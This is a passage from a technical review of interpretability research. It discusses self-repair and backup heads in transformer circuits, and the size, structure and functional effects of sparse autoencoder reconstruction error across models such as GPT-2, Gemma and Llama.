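The dose law could explain some of the irregularity that Rushing and Nanda reported. Suppose a unit has a slope of −0.4. If a resample ablation takes the core from +1 to −1, the unit's contribution rises by 0.8. If a different replacement prompt takes the core only to +½, the contribution rises by 0.2. The unit follows the same rule both times, but an experimenter who doesn't track the dose would see its self-repair vary fourfold.

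Mean ablation has a similar problem. With a balanced set of prompts, its dose is near 0 on average. But the dose is divided by the difference between the core's two values, so it can be very large for a pair of statements whose values are close together. Some of what looks like noise in self-repair may therefore come from the intervention. Measuring how much would require repeating the experiments on ordinary text at controlled doses, which requires deciding what the matched opposite of an ordinary sentence is.

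### What the 68 units do and don't establish

Of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff.

The 68 units passed a test for a nonzero slope, which doesn't show that a line fits their measurements well. For seven of them, a single line explains less than 20% of the variation. The fit improves when true and false statements have separate intercepts, which explains 82 to 91% of the variation for the median unit in each model. The researchers chose the units in advance because their output vectors promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". This was a sensible way to avoid selecting units already known to compensate, but it means that 68 out of 81 isn't an estimate for the whole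 network.

The weights provide further support. A unit's slope tends to be steeper when the vector the core writes is closely aligned with the vector the unit reads, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. We would expect this if the slope reflects the network's wiring and isn't a product of the experiment. However, the alignment predicts the size of the slope but not its sign, and it predicts the unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well.

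Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether rescaling could explain their results. Changing the divisor can enlarge or shrink a contribution but can't change its sign, so it can't explain a neuron that goes from opposing the verdict to supporting it. To bound the effect, they measured the divisor at each dose for the featured neurons in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In the most extreme case, Qwen's neuron went from −2.86 to +4.08 on true statements, a rise of 6.94. The change in the divisor multiplied contributions by 0.89, which by itself would have raised −2.86 by 0.315, or 4.5% of that rise.

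This 4.5% is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. It comes from three neurons and an intervention that swaps in a signal instead of removing one, and a swap needn't reduce the norm of the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues say their check doesn't apply to deletion, where the normalization divisor tends to shrink.

The larger difficulty is that the word "counterweight" doesn't distinguish opposition from backup. A negative slope means that a unit contributes more when the core's signal weakens, which is equally true of a graded backup. One attention direction in Mistral, with an intercept of +0.302 and a slope of −0.083, counts as one of the 52 counterweights. Its fitted contribution is +0.22 in the intact model and +0.39 when the core's signal is inverted. Most people would call it a backup, because it supports the right verdict in both cases, and more strongly when the core fails.

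Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten IOI heads their intervention could reach follow the dose law, all with negative slopes. They conclude that the backup behavior comes from releasing a coupling that was already active. The steady response is evidence against the idea that the heads are completely idle until a threshold is reached. But the slopes alone don't show that the heads were opposing the correct name, and three of the ten heads didn't follow the law.

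### Opposition without any ablation

All the evidence so far comes from disturbed models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for opposition between layers in undisturbed ones. They ran models from seven families on about 100,000 tokens and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

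In five model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tended to point partly opposite to that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the length used in Llama 3.1 8B, would typically have a similarity within 0.016 of zero. Layers further apart did not show this pattern. It appeared only about a fifth of the way through OLMo's training, so the models learn it.

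Patrawala and colleagues next changed how much of the earlier layer's output the next layer received. Doubling it strengthened the next layer's opposition and reducing it weakened the opposition, again almost linearly. When they removed the earlier layer's output entirely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network, whereas a pure counterweight would have stopped. This response resembles the graded backup, which helps more as its target weakens. They warn that such an extreme change takes the model into states it never normally reaches, and that a separate self-repair mechanism may be responsible.

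The opposition is also selective. They calculated how the next layer responds to small changes in its input along different directions. In pairs of layers with strong opposition, the later layer canceled the earlier layer's output almost completely along some directions and reinforced it along others. They suggest that one layer adds several features and the next, which has more context, removes those that don't fit. In the number 1,808,202, for example, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at one of the tokens, and the next layer might remove the wrong ones. They haven't tested this explanation.

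These findings make standing opposition much more plausible in general, since it occurs on nearly every token of ordinary text. They don't show that it accounts for self-repair of a particular answer, because a vector can point partly against another without lowering the logit that the other raised. The two model families without the pattern are Phi and GPT-2, and the IOI model is a GPT-2 model. Patrawala and colleagues think dropout may be the reason, because both families' designs include it. If they are right, dropout discourages one form of opposition between layers, whether or not it also encourages backup heads.

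### Why there might be spare heads

Rushing and Nanda discuss an explanation that would make backups unsurprising even if the network had no need to protect against damage. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a rough prediction at every layer, and many components each reduce the remaining error. Several heads could then be able to copy a name. An early head copies it and leaves a signal that this has been done, so later heads do not copy it again. If an experimenter ablates the early head, the error remains and a later head copies the name.

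Rushing and Nanda have some evidence for this. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also start copying names in IOI when given the residual stream that the regular name movers receive, before those heads have added their output. And a head in GPT-2 Medium contributes less when Rushing and Nanda add its own output to its input, and the more they add, the less it contributes. We would expect this if the output includes a signal that the work is complete.

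The iterative inference hypothesis doesn't fit every component. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. The S-inhibition heads are also hard to explain this way, because they pass information to specific later heads instead of directly improving a prediction. The hypothesis may therefore describe the late stage of IOI, where heads write names to the output, but not the earlier stages that determine which name to write.

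If the hypothesis is correct for that late stage, the backup heads are "dormant" only on IOI prompts. They would be part of the model's ordinary name-copying mechanism, contributing little when the name movers have already copied the name. A circuit drawn from IOI prompts alone would wrongly suggest that GPT-2 small has eight heads that serve only as backups.

### What would settle it for IOI

Under both readings, later heads contribute more after the name movers are ablated. The readings differ on what those heads do in the intact model. If they are dormant backups, they have almost no effect there and start contributing when the name movers fail. If they are in standing opposition, their contribution already depends on the name movers' signal, and a small change in that signal produces a small change in their contribution.

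Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, but their results don't fit either extreme well. Together, the eight backups already give the correct name a little support in the intact model. Their response also grew as one, two and then three name movers were removed, which is more like a graded backup than a switch. This response affects the model's output, since holding the backups at their original outputs after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. That is about half of the 1.11 the backups had gained in direct contributions, so other components probably make up for some of the loss when the backups can't.

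In the best current description of IOI, therefore, several heads help a little before the ablation and more after it, while the negative name movers oppose the correct name before the ablation and oppose it less afterwards. The dose law may well describe both groups, because it allows any intercept, but it rules out a sharp switch in the heads that follow it.

A more decisive experiment would weaken the name movers' signal in small steps, with the LayerNorm divisors fixed, and separately plot each backup head's direct contribution to the logit difference. A flat stretch followed by a jump would mean the head is a backup that switches on. A straight line that starts below zero would mean it is a counterweight, and one that starts at or above zero and rises would mean it is a graded backup. The answer could differ among the eight backup heads.

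The experimenter should also compare the results with undisturbed prompts, because the name movers' output varies naturally from sentence to sentence. If the backups contribute more on sentences where the name movers are weaker, and by the amount the line predicts, the coupling is part of how the intact model computes, and a circuit that omits it is incomplete even on ordinary text. If the relationship appears only after an intervention, the circuit may be a fair account of normal behavior that doesn't extend to a damaged model. Sentence difficulty could affect both groups of heads, so the sentences would need to be otherwise closely matched.

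## What sparse autoencoder reconstruction error contains

The circuits discussed so far are made of attention heads, MLPs and neurons, whose outputs add up exactly to the residual stream. A circuit made of features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an unexplained residual even before any ablation, because the features don't quite add up to the activation they are meant to describe. The usual measure of this reconstruction error, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), is 0 for a perfect SAE and 1 for one that always returns the mean activation.

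### Larger dictionaries and the floor

The obvious response to a high FVU is to train a larger dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this at OpenAI with up to 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4. They fixed the number k of features active on each token and varied the number n in the dictionary. The error fell as a power of n, but the curve fitted much better with a constant added:

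FVU(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k).

The fitted values were α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k, A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k) and B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k). With 50 active features (k = 50), the formula becomes 1.68 · n^(−0.181) + 0.192. This gives an FVU of 0.33 with a million features and 0.27 with 16 million, with a lower limit of 0.192 however many features are added. Increasing k reduces this limit only slightly, from 0.199 at k = 32 to 0.177 at k = 128. The formula holds only while k is far smaller than the length of the activation vector, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that length.

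Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a constant. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can barely compress. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a check from the same work. On random Gaussian vectors with the same number of dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations, the error fell as the dictionary grew with an exponent of about 0.04, compared with 0.26 on the real activations. At those rates, a tenfold larger dictionary removes about 9% of the error on noise and 45% on real activations. A mixture of the two would give an error curve that looks flat at the dictionary sizes anyone can train, although it would still be falling.

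The constant therefore describes the range of sizes that people have measured and isn't a proven limit. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely large dictionary could have a direction for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature, but we would learn nothing about the model from it, so a low FVU doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

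### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Engels and colleagues call all of the unexplained variance "dark matter", after the unseen mass that astronomers infer from its gravity. Earlier in 2024, Anthropic had used the term differently, for features that a model has but that are too rare for any SAE to have learned yet. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, repeat an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

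Missing features can add very little to a dictionary's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), even when there are many of them. For example, a dictionary could lack features for all the London boroughs without a noticeable change in its FVU. Suppose a missing feature is active on one token in a million, and its absence causes an error on that token equal to half the average variance. It adds 0.0000005 to the FVU, and a thousand such features add 0.0005.

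An SAE can explain most of the variance in its data while recovering few of the true features, so explained variance doesn't measure the share of features found. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues knew the true features because they had generated the data from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but only 7 to 9% of the true directions had a close match in the dictionary, and almost all of those were among the most common. When all features were equally common, the SAEs explained 67% of the variance and matched only three directions. Real activations have correlations that these data lacked, so the percentages may not apply to them.

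The survey also notes that people use "dark matter" for the share of influence in a circuit that passes through error nodes, and for the share of prompts that a method fails to explain. None of these figures can be converted into another.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tested whether reconstruction error has structure or is pure noise. They ran Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary text, using published SAEs for each model. They fit each regression on 150,000 activations and tested it on about 97,000 others.

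They first fitted a matrix to predict the error vector x − SAE(x) from the activation x. The prediction accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error (R²), depending on the SAE, and for less with larger dictionaries and more active features. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with x, so the regression was not just correcting for the reconstructions being about 10% shorter than the activations. If it were, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity close to 1.

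Engels and colleagues summarize this result by saying that the regression predicts about half of the error vector. Shi and colleagues caution that the R² is an average over coordinates, which can differ from the share of the total error that the regression explains. If one coordinate has a variance of 99 and an R² of 10%, and another has a variance of 1 and an R² of 90%, the average R² is 50%, but the regression explains 11% of the total variance.

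The second regression predicted the squared length of the error. Its R² was mostly between 70% and 95%, but much lower in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the length of the activation or the model's loss, did considerably worse, except in the first few layers, where the token's identity did better. The tokens that a small SAE reconstructs badly are mostly the ones that a bigger SAE reconstructs badly, so multiplying the small SAE's squared errors by one constant gives a good estimate of the bigger one's.

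Missing features would let a linear probe predict the error's squared length. Suppose the error consists of two features at right angles, with lengths 3 and 2 when active. The squared length is 9, 4 or 13, depending on which are active. A probe that adds 3 times the component along the first direction to 2 times the component along the second gives the same three numbers. With Gaussian noise centered on zero, a linear probe can't predict the squared length at all, because a vector and its opposite have the same length.

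Engels and colleagues therefore propose that the error has three sources:

x − SAE(x) = features not yet learned + dense component + introduced error.

The dense component is anything in the activation that needs too many directions for a sparse code to represent. The introduced error comes from the SAE itself, which may learn a feature's direction slightly wrong or incorrectly estimate how much of the feature is present. In the version published in 2025, Engels and colleagues present introduced error as a new type of error.

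### The linear and nonlinear parts

The regression divides the error into the part it predicts, called the linear error, and the rest, called the nonlinear error. In a middle layer of each Gemma model, the variance in the nonlinear error hardly changed as the dictionary grew, as long as the number of active features stayed about the same. It fell somewhat at two other layers of each model, but there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure.

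The name "nonlinear error" suggests that the language model has nonlinear features which the SAE can't capture. A little algebra shows that the quantity is something else. The best linear prediction of x from x is x itself. Write L(x) for the best linear prediction of SAE(x) from x. The best linear prediction of the error is then x − L(x), and what remains is

[ x − SAE(x) ] − [ x − L(x) ] = L(x) − SAE(x).

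The nonlinear error is how far the SAE's output is from a linear function of its input. An SAE that switches features on and off will have some nonlinear error even if the language model represents every feature linearly.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features, Engels and colleagues extrapolated the trends to larger dictionaries. With W for the number of features, the fit as Shi and colleagues print it is

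FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317).

The exponent has to be negative for the curve to fall with size, as the plotted one does. With a positive exponent, a million features would give an FVU above 200, far worse than always guessing the mean. The nonlinear part is a horizontal line at 0.122. At a million features the three parts are:

- absent features: 2.708 × 1,000,000^(−0.317) = 0.034
- linear error that persists: 0.186 − 0.122 = 0.064
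- nonlinear error: 0.122

They add up to 0.220. The same calculation at other sizes gives:

| Features in the dictionary | Absent features | Persistent linear error | Nonlinear error | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.034 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.220 |
| 100,000,000 (extrapolated) | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.194 |

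On these figures, more than half of the reconstruction error of a million-feature dictionary is nonlinear, and only about 15% comes from features that a larger dictionary would learn. Halving that 15% would require a dictionary about nine times as large.

The split assumes that both trends continue beyond the largest dictionary anyone has measured. The border between absent features and persistent linear error is the least certain part because it depends entirely on where the fitted curve levels off. If the true floor were 0.15 and the FVU at a million features were still 0.22, absent features would account for 0.070 and persistent linear error for 0.028. The fitted floor of 0.186 is close to the 0.189 that Gao's formula gives for GPT-4 at k = 60. But Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to the same length before measuring the error, so some of this agreement may be coincidence.

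"Absent features" is also an interpretation of the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary grows. An SAE can reduce its error without finding anything new. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data with exactly two true features, each a round cloud of points. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed directions scored better on the usual training objective than the best dictionary of two, because it could approximate different parts of each cloud. Some of the 0.034 may therefore come from dividing features the SAE already has more finely.

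### Do the two parts differ in kind?

A regression will split any vector into a predictable and an unpredictable part, so Engels and colleagues looked for other differences between the two. They repeated the length test on each part for 329 SAEs. The squared length of the nonlinear error was much harder to predict from the activation than that of the linear error, as we would expect if the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features.

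They next took a 16,000-feature SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large and trained a new SAE on each error. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.54 for the SAE trained on the linear error and 0.59 for the one trained on the nonlinear error. The linear error was easier to reconstruct, as expected, but both results are poor. If the linear error consisted mostly of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would capture, the new SAE should have explained more than 46% of its variance.

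These two SAEs' features also differed in how easily a language model could describe them. For 1,000 features from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description based on texts that activate the feature, then used it to predict which other texts would activate the feature. It did about five percentage points better on features from the linear error. But such scores are a weak guide to whether a feature is real. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with parts frozen at their random starting values scored 0.87 on a similar test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

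The two parts did not differ much in their effect on the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which raises the prediction loss, and then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each part recovered roughly as much of the lost performance as its size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part. So nobody can dismiss the nonlinear error as harmless on the grounds that it is unstructured. (How the damage compares with that of a random change of the same length is a separate matter.)

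Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had mixed success. An SAE's encoder selects the active features in a single quick step and may miss better ones. In one attempt, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that adds features one at a time to reduce the remaining error. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part stayed almost the same.

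The other attempt used SAEs for the components that feed into layer 20. Their reconstructions predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total error. This may help a circuit analysis by linking some of the error at one layer to named features earlier in the model. Layer 20's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this result is less informative because the nonlinear error is defined as L(x) − SAE(x), which includes that reconstruction.

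### Rival accounts of the floor

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for why reconstruction error stops falling, or seems to. These explanations imply different results when the dictionary grows but the number of active features stays fixed.

| Proposed cause | Error as the dictionary grows | What else should reduce the error |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features | Keeps falling slowly, with no real floor | Training on text where those features are common |
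| Dense component | Almost flat | Allowing more active features |
| Curved or multidimensional features | Falls more slowly where activations have more dimensions, and levels off higher where they curve more | A dictionary whose units are not single directions |
| Encoder failure | Flat if the encoder keeps making the same mistakes | A better way to choose the active features |
| Very large activations | FVU is low at every size, because it hides most of the error | Measuring the error outside the dominant direction |

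#### Rare features

Dictionaries learn common features first, so enlarging them adds rarer features that explain less additional variance. If this were the only cause of the remaining error, training on a narrow subject should help a lot, because features that are rare in general text are common there. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 of both Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size, at every level of sparsity. The linear error shrank, so the remaining error was smaller and a larger share of it was nonlinear.

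The result supports the rare-feature account of the linear error. Some of the gain may have a more trivial explanation, because the researchers put all the questions into the same format, which a dictionary can exploit. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features a domain needs. That is hard to reconcile with the remaining nonlinear error, unless none of that error reflects anything the model uses.

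#### Dense components

A sparse code can also lose information that its dictionary can represent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove this for a simplified case in which an activation has one stable component and a second one, of total size b, that spreads randomly over D further directions. The dictionary contains the directions of both components, so without a sparsity penalty the reconstruction would be exact. The penalty subtracts a fixed amount t from every coefficient and sets those smaller than t to zero.

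Spreading the second component over more directions makes each coefficient smaller, typically b/√D. What matters is the ratio u = t√D / b, which compares the threshold with a typical coefficient. Ma and colleagues show that the expected share of the second component's energy that survives is at most

√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u.

Let t be a tenth of b. With 100 directions, u is 1 and at most 48% of the component survives. With 400 directions, at most 5% survives, and with 900, at most 0.3%. The component is equally large in all three cases. They prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features. Adding features wouldn't help, because the dictionary already has all the right ones.

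This account fits both the drop in Gao's floor as k rises and the flat nonlinear error at fixed sparsity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related theoretical conclusion, that SAEs generally can't fully recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse. Neither proof shows that real activations have a dense component or how large it would be.

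#### Curved and multidimensional features

Some features may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle. If an SAE can use only one direction at a time to reconstruct a circle, the average squared error is 5.0% of the squared radius with eight equally spaced directions and 1.3% with 16, and adding more reduces it further. If two features can be active together, four directions are enough to reconstruct a flat circle exactly. Reconstruction error becomes a serious problem when a shape has many dimensions or bends out of any flat space that the active features can span.

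Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested this idea with 844 published SAEs covering all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they estimated how fast error falls with dictionary size. They also measured the intrinsic dimension and curvature of the manifold, or shape, on which the layer's activations lie. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally, and curvature is how far the manifold departs from a flat surface. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how fast error falls. For layers left out of the fit, the two properties together predicted this rate better than any curve based on depth alone.

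In a trained model, dimension and curvature change together, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds on which they could vary the two separately. On those with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension by itself explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature explained 9%. But curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest dictionary, and dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed the completely flat manifolds almost perfectly.

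The artificial data are good evidence that curvature can produce something like a floor, but the evidence from Gemma is weaker. Most layers have SAEs in only two sizes, so Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at just three layers of each model. The floors were higher where curvature and dimension were higher, but the three layers in each of the two models would all fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 36. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether any error would remain with an unlimited dictionary, and Shi and colleagues likewise say that curvature alone doesn't imply a permanent floor.

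#### Encoder failure

A poor encoder is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error, because choosing features better with gradient pursuit barely reduced it. The experiment doesn't rule this cause out completely, since gradient pursuit isn't guaranteed to find the best combination of features and the dictionary was trained together with the weaker encoder. Training can also leave many features inactive, which makes the dictionary effectively much smaller. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of the features in a large SAE could stop activating altogether unless they took precautions. With those precautions, only 7% of the 16 million features were inactive, so inactive features can't explain much of the error floor they measured.

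#### Very large activations

The last account concerns FVU itself. Language models often produce enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, such as the first one. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models a single direction held 70 to 99.9% of all the variance as a result. An SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, which makes the whole reconstruction look excellent. With w for the direction's share of the variance,

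FVU = w × FVU(in that direction) + (1 − w) × FVU(everywhere else).

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99.89% of the variance lay along one dominant direction. The SAE failed to reconstruct a third of the remaining variance, but because that remainder was only about 0.11% of the total, the SAE still explained 99.96% of the variance overall (an FVU of 0.0004).

Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, which reduced the error in the other directions by 34% in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Standard SAEs with 64 active features had left 12 to 33% of the variance in those other directions unexplained, so most of that error must have another cause. Very large activations therefore don't explain the error floor, and in many models they make it look lower than it is. This correction doesn't apply directly to the Gemma fit of 0.186, because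 Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text, where most of the very large activations would be.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and no experiment so far has measured how much of the error floor each accounts for. Results from the narrow medical SAEs suggest that the linear error contains rare features. Larger dictionaries and a better encoder did little to reduce the nonlinear error, so the best current candidates for it are dense or curved structure and errors that the SAE introduces.

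### Why predictable error need not be a missing mechanism

A high R² can seem like proof that the SAE has overlooked something organized. But the error is always perfectly predictable from the activation, since anyone can compute it by running the SAE and subtracting. What Engels and colleagues discovered is that a linear function gets surprisingly far. Three invented SAEs show how little follows from that:

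- One has every feature except the one for French text, which is at right angles to the others. Its error is the French component of the activation.
- Another has every feature, but the activation also contains random noise in 500 other directions, which the SAE drops. Its error is the noise.
- The last has every feature and makes each of them 10% too weak. Its error is a tenth of the activation.

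In each case, a linear map predicts the error vector with an R² of 100%, although only the first SAE lacks a feature. The regression can show that the SAE consistently omits or weakens part of the activation, but not whether that part is a feature or noise that was already there.

The length of the error can be predictable from the activation for reasons that have little to do with what the error contains. Suppose a general-purpose SAE reconstructs activations badly on medical text and well on other text. If the activations have a direction for medical text, a probe along that direction will predict a long error vector, even when the SAE has learned that direction and the error contains none of it.

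Error that a linear map can't predict may still matter. Many SAEs set a feature to zero when its strength is below a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a strength of 2 is preserved and a strength of 0.8 becomes zero. The error grows with the feature's strength up to the threshold and then drops to zero, so no straight line fits it. This error counts mostly as nonlinear, even though it comes from a known feature. A later component might well depend on the small values that the SAE discards.

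Even a feature the dictionary really lacks isn't by itself a missing mechanism. If an SAE had no feature for the position signal in IOI, for example, the signal would probably end up in the linear error, along with everything else the SAE leaves out at that token. To show that the error contained part of the IOI mechanism, a researcher would have to separate the signal from the rest, describe what it represents on new prompts, and find that the name mover heads attend to the wrong name without it.

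## Whether reconstruction error matters to the model's computation

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures the size of the reconstruction error, but the model may respond strongly to an error in some directions and not at all in others. Suppose an activation has 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, and the model's predictions depend equally on 100 of them and not on the rest. An error confined to the other 668 does no damage, however large it is. A random error has on average 100/768, or 13%, of its squared length in the 100 dimensions that matter. If damage is proportional to the squared length in those dimensions (a good approximation for small errors), an error that lies entirely in them does about 7.7 times as much damage as a random error of the same length.

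### Random errors of the same length

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee compared the effects of SAE reconstruction errors and random errors on a model's predictions. He ran GPT-2 small on two million tokens and replaced the residual stream at one layer with its SAE reconstruction. In another run he replaced it with random points, each as far from the original activation as the reconstruction was. He measured how much each replacement changed the next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer.

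Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations. The excess wasn't due to SAEs' tendency to make activations too short, or to a few extreme tokens. Errors at neighboring tokens reinforcing one another couldn't fully explain it either, because when he replaced the activation at a single token, the reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of a random error on that token's prediction. He called the errors pathological and suggested that SAEs make systematic mistakes and may miss important parts of what the model represents.

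His random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In the example with 100 relevant dimensions, an error would need only 29 to 59% of its squared length in those dimensions to produce ratios of 2.2 to 4.5. Reconstruction errors could meet this condition simply by tending to lie along the directions in which activations vary most.

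In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested more realistic directions, though not SAE errors. They moved an activation toward either another real activation or a random vector with the same covariance as real activations, meaning it varies as much in each direction as they do. The model's predictions changed sooner when the move was toward the real activation.

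Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Moving a tenth of the way from x to y gives 0.9x + 0.1y, which adds some of y but also weakens everything in x. An SAE error doesn't necessarily weaken x. They therefore moved x along the difference between two other activations, and found that real activations and random vectors with the same covariance had almost the same effect. Heimersheim has since noted on the earlier report that he is less confident in its result.

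Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's test and confirmed that reconstructions do much more damage than random errors that are equally likely to point in any direction. But at layer 6, changes of the same length along the new directions did about as much damage as the reconstructions. At most other layers, the damage from these changes was closer to that of the reconstructions than the damage from Gurnee's random errors had been. The match varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why.

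### What remains of the claim

The errors no longer look pathological on average, at least in GPT-2 small. The result also weakens the argument that such damage reveals missing features, because random vectors with the right covariance do similar damage without containing any particular feature that an SAE failed to capture.

The errors still do roughly as much damage as an equally large change in a direction in which activations normally vary, so treating an FVU of 0.2 as a little evenly spread noise underestimates their effect. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Engels and colleagues that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error both affect the model's loss.

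Averages may also hide unusually harmful errors on particular tokens. Gurnee compared the errors from individual reconstructions with 500 random errors each. Many of the reconstruction errors did about as much damage as a typical random error, but many others did far more. Lee and Heimersheim mainly compared averages, and say the pattern was less clear in the individual cases they examined.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions. These SAEs generally have large reconstruction errors but change the predictions little. When the researchers moved layer 6 activations further along the direction of the error, the effect stayed small up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. The average distance between two activations at that layer is about 82, so even quite large errors in these directions had little effect. Ranking SAEs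 by FVU would still penalize such errors.

Another experiment suggests that SAE features leave out something about real activations. GPT-2's predictions change little when an activation moves slightly away from its real value, as if each real activation were on a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested artificial activations made of SAE features and reports that they lacked these plateaus, even when their features matched some statistical and geometric properties of those in real activations. But the artificial activations weren't reconstructions of real ones, so the missing property may be in how features combine and not in the reconstruction error.

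### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

To find out where the error matters for a particular task, a researcher can include it in the circuit. Marks and colleagues do this in their sparse feature circuits, which use separate SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output at each layer. They write each activation as

a = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + e,

where fᵢ is the amount of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and e is the reconstruction error. (This leaves out the SAE's constant offset.) Each feature becomes a node in the graph, and e becomes an error node. Since the terms add up to exactly a, dividing the activation this way doesn't change the model's output.

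The method scores each node using pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For this pair, the outcome could be the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". The score estimates how much the outcome would change if the node took its value from the other prompt. If a feature goes from 1 to 2 and the outcome rises by 0.3 for each unit of the feature, the score is 0.3. The method scores error nodes the same way, except that their values are vectors. Nodes with large scores make up the circuit, and researchers test it by mean-ablating all the others.

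*What is the functional role of SAE errors* follows up this work in the 26-layer model Gemma 2 2B. The prompts contain a distracting noun, such as "assistants" in "The girls that the assistants hate", where the correct next word is a plural verb such as "go". As in the work by Marks and colleagues, removing the residual stream's error nodes did far more damage than removing those of the attention and MLP outputs. Part of this difference is expected, because the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, while an attention or MLP output is only one addition.

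A circuit of about 1,000 nodes, including error nodes, had an average faithfulness of 0.83, where 1 would match the full model. This average was misleading because near-zero denominators again made some scores extreme. On the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts where the model clearly preferred the right verb, the average was 0.53. The circuit worked on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest, like the patchy circuit in the invented example.

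Few people could read a diagram of 1,000 nodes, so a circuit drawn for interpretation usually has to be smaller. Researchers need to measure the smaller circuit's faithfulness separately, because a high score for a large circuit doesn't show that the few nodes in the diagram account for the behavior.

### Restoring features after removing the errors

The same researchers then kept all the features but replaced the residual stream's error nodes with their averages at the last token, except in the final two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. Either the earlier errors must have contained something the model needed, or replacing them with averages must have disrupted what remained.

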